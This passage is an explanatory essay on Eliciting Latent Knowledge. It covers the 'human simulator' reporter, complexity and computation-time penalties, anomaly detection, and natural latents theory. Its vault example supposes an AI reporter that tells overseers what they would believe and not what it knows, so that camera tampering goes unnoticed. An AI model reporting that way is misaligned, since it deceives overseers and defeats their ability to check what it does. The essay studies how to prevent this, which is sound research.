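Christiano and colleagues propose a training method and then look for a case that would defeat it. For example, someone who operates the vault and knows which tricks they used could write the labels, but a reporter could still do well in training by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could teach people about further tricks, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training it did. People could instead adopt the best predictive model as their own, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds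 to "diamond", and then they could no longer answer the question.

### Why distance between the models matters

If better labels aren't enough, training could penalise the human simulator for some other property, such as complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the translator's task, unlike the simulator's, grows as the two ontologies become more different.

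In an invented example, specifying the simulator takes 1,000 units of description, whatever the predictor is like. The translator needs 100 units to find the diamond if the predictor represents solid objects, and more as the predictor's model moves further from the human one: 500 for molecules, 900 for atoms and 1,300 for fields. A penalty on complexity then selects the translator for the first three predictors and the simulator for the last. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how complicated the translation could become.

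Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that rely on the predictor's last steps. A translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that the diamond was gone, while a simulator would seem to need the finished video. But if a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond for ever, and only then decides whether to steal it, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. The simulator then gives its wrong answer before the translator can give the right one. They thought penalising computation time was more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's computations.

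They worry most about a messy model whose parts a person would not recognise as abstractions. An AI might also predict events from laws about whole societies, without referring to any individual's beliefs. They don't expect the most likely mismatch to resemble the one between atoms and quantum fields.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a later strategy that tries to avoid translating "diamond". Researchers would find the normal reason the camera shows a diamond when nobody has tampered with it, then check whether that reason still applies in each new case. This check could also flag harmless changes, such as a new type of camera, so someone would still have to judge which changes matter.

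Another approach doesn't use human answers as the training target. Anthropic researchers introduced it for language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The autoencoder compresses a model's activations into a description in ordinary language, then rebuilds the activations from that description. This removes one reason for the descriptions to imitate human judgement, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the words keep their usual meanings, since a description could help rebuild the activations and still mislead a reader.

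Even a perfect translator can report only what the predictor represents. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that replaces all sensor data with what the sensors would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. From then on, the diamond's location has no effect on the data. By the logic of state abstraction, a predictor trained only on those data may treat worlds with and without the diamond as the same.

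### Can an algorithm extend human concepts?

Some researchers suspect that no algorithm can safely find the translation from easy examples alone. Their argument supposes that such an algorithm exists. Given a suitable predictor and correct labels for a set of easy cases, it produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Since that answer must be correct, one can add the case to the easy set, train a new predictor and run the algorithm again. If the process never gets stuck, it could eventually classify every case correctly.

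Those cases would include some where people haven't yet decided how their concepts apply. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To apply "healthy" and "diamond" correctly to these cases, the algorithm would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the easy examples may not contain that information. The researchers who made this argument were unable to prove it.

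Critics of the argument replied that a series of extensions might not cover every case. An algorithm that classifies essays could learn to ignore one blank space at the end, then two, then three, and never reach a harder essay. Repeating the process also can't produce more information than the original examples contained, so its success depends on how much information they held.

The most useful reply for an overseer is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and the AI could then choose plans that leave the dog plainly healthy. This only works if the reporter can identify strange cases. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules, for example, would examine the dog and call it healthy.

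### Natural latents

*Core assumptions of ELK* argues that any solution to the diamond problem depends on the diamond being a natural abstraction for both people and the predictor. This refers to the *natural abstraction hypothesis* of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that we should expect many kinds of learners to converge on them.

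The most precise version is in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). A *latent* is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
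- **Redundancy:** each set of observations is enough to work out Λ without the other, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example in which Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy of only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The set of green lines is a natural latent for the two pictures. It is redundant because either picture reveals it, and it mediates between them because Alice's picture doesn't help someone who already knows the green lines predict Bob's purple lines. A single green line is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the pictures share the other green lines too. Alice's whole picture mediates, but Bob's picture doesn't reveal her purple lines, so her picture isn't redundant.

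Suppose Carol and Dan make the same predictions about the two pictures. Carol uses the green lines as her latent, and Dan may use any latent that mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Carol's latent must then be a function of Dan's, because Dan's latent has to capture everything the two pictures share, and the green lines are what they share. They also prove the converse, that only natural latents guarantee a translation for every latent Dan could choose. Dan could choose Alice's whole picture, or Bob's. Carol's latent can be a function of each only if it can be determined from either picture alone, which is the redundancy condition.

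The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Both batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

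Of the four senses of a match, this guarantee concerns readout. Dan's model could consist of Alice's whole picture, with no separate feature for the green lines. A function that extracts the lines exists, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated it is, and Dan may never use it. The reporter in the vault would still have to learn that function, so natural latents don't rule out the human simulator.

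The theorem also requires Carol and Dan to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into two sets. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2024) points out in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that mixing in a tiny amount of a different distribution can invalidate the result. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier version allowed latents that the observations determine only probabilistically, which made its guarantees less satisfactory. In the post that introduced the 2025 paper, they report proving that wherever such a latent exists, one that meets the stricter definition exists too. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, they test the mathematics by checking how it applies to ordinary physical systems.

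### Which concepts are natural?

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed state of one portion is little help in predicting the state of another.

*An Ontology of Representations* disputes that such abstractions follow from the physics alone. Even deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules requires choosing which microscopic states to group together. The essay concludes that today's models are converging on the world at a human scale, filtered through human instruments and theories. A supporter can reply that an overseer needs an agent to share this human-scale view, not to represent the world as it ultimately is. But the objection still matters for agents that use different sensors from humans or work at different scales.

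Concepts that depend on human purposes are harder for the hypothesis to explain. The age of a dish may be close to a natural latent, since the glaze, the maker's mark and the wear on the base can all indicate it. But the rule that an antique is at least a hundred years old is a convention, and a robot could model every dish perfectly without it. The owner can easily give the robot that number, but no single number would settle what counts as a healthy dog.

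Human concepts also change, so a translation into human terms could become outdated even if the agent's model stayed the same. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people on different continents formed similar concepts for stable features of the world, but that the boundaries of scientific concepts have repeatedly changed as explanations improved.

### Convergence between models

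Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained networks largely converge on common representations. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes an example involving embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent inputs such as sentences. Researchers translated between the embedding spaces of different models without any matched pairs to learn from, which is possible only if the spaces have much the same shape. But models trained on human writing could have similar representations because of that writing, so this is weak evidence about what an agent would learn from reward alone.

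*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies when models of similar tasks must share structure. According to the paper, it is still unclear how far representations converge, but they could do so because training favours simple representations or because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. The second cause would explain why narrow agents differ so much, and it is consistent with the theorems that link many goals to a model of the world.

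*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that efficient prediction favours features that stay useful when conditions change. These features tend to correspond to causes if the learner meets many kinds of intervention and the world consists of roughly separate mechanisms. Otherwise, a feature may be stable without being a cause, like the height of the opponent's paddle in Pong.

An agent that learns to predict can also form different concepts from one that learns to choose actions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that group states under labels and score each grouping by how well it predicts its own labels. A coarse grouping can score higher than the true one even though it merges two states that require different actions. In the extreme case, a grouping with only one label always predicts the next label correctly. The paper proposes scoring groupings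 by the value of the agent's actions instead, which would keep those two states separate. Reward-trained agents therefore won't necessarily learn the concepts that predictive agents converge on.

### What reward-trained agents can show

Critics have asked supporters of the hypothesis what would count as evidence against it, if not systems that use different abstractions. The claim that different learners converge on the same concepts is separate from the claim that people use those concepts too.

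AlphaZero provides some evidence that agents learn human concepts, since it learned to represent material and threats of checkmate without seeing a human game. Other agents provide evidence against this. DQN and PPO grouped the states of the same maze differently, and KataGo's estimates of whether a group of stones was safe failed when the stones formed a ring.

The Pong agents may not be the clear failure of convergence they appear to be. In ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height. That shared height is probably close to a natural latent for the two objects, because either one reveals it and little else connects them. An agent that follows the paddle is tracking the shared height. People treat the ball and the paddle as separate objects because they have seen many balls without paddles, which the agent never has. The natural latent theorem doesn't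 strictly apply, though, since DQN learns to predict reward, not what the screen will show.

A fair test would need agents with broader experience. Researchers could train them in many versions of Pong, with opponents that follow the ball, stand still or move at random. The agents would also have goals other than winning the point. Before training, the researchers would calculate from the games which variables nearly meet the two conditions, including some that have no everyday name. They would then train agents with different algorithms, rewards and random starting points.

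The hypothesis would gain support if the agents' features agreed more closely as the games became more varied, and if the variables on the list became easier to read than in untrained networks. Interventions would also have to show that the agents use these variables. The support would be stronger if the agents also converged on the variables without names, because the researchers could not have found those just by looking for human concepts. If the agents converged on a variable that fails the conditions and never affects reward, that would suggest that something else, such as the design of the networks, caused the convergence.

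Evidence against the hypothesis would be a set of agents that play equally well in all versions of the game, including new ones, but divide it up in ways that no simple function can translate between. A failure in a version unlike anything in training would be much weaker evidence.

The agents might also converge on concepts that people don't share. These concepts would be easy to translate between agents but hard to translate into human terms. Overseers might then have to learn them, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles began to do.
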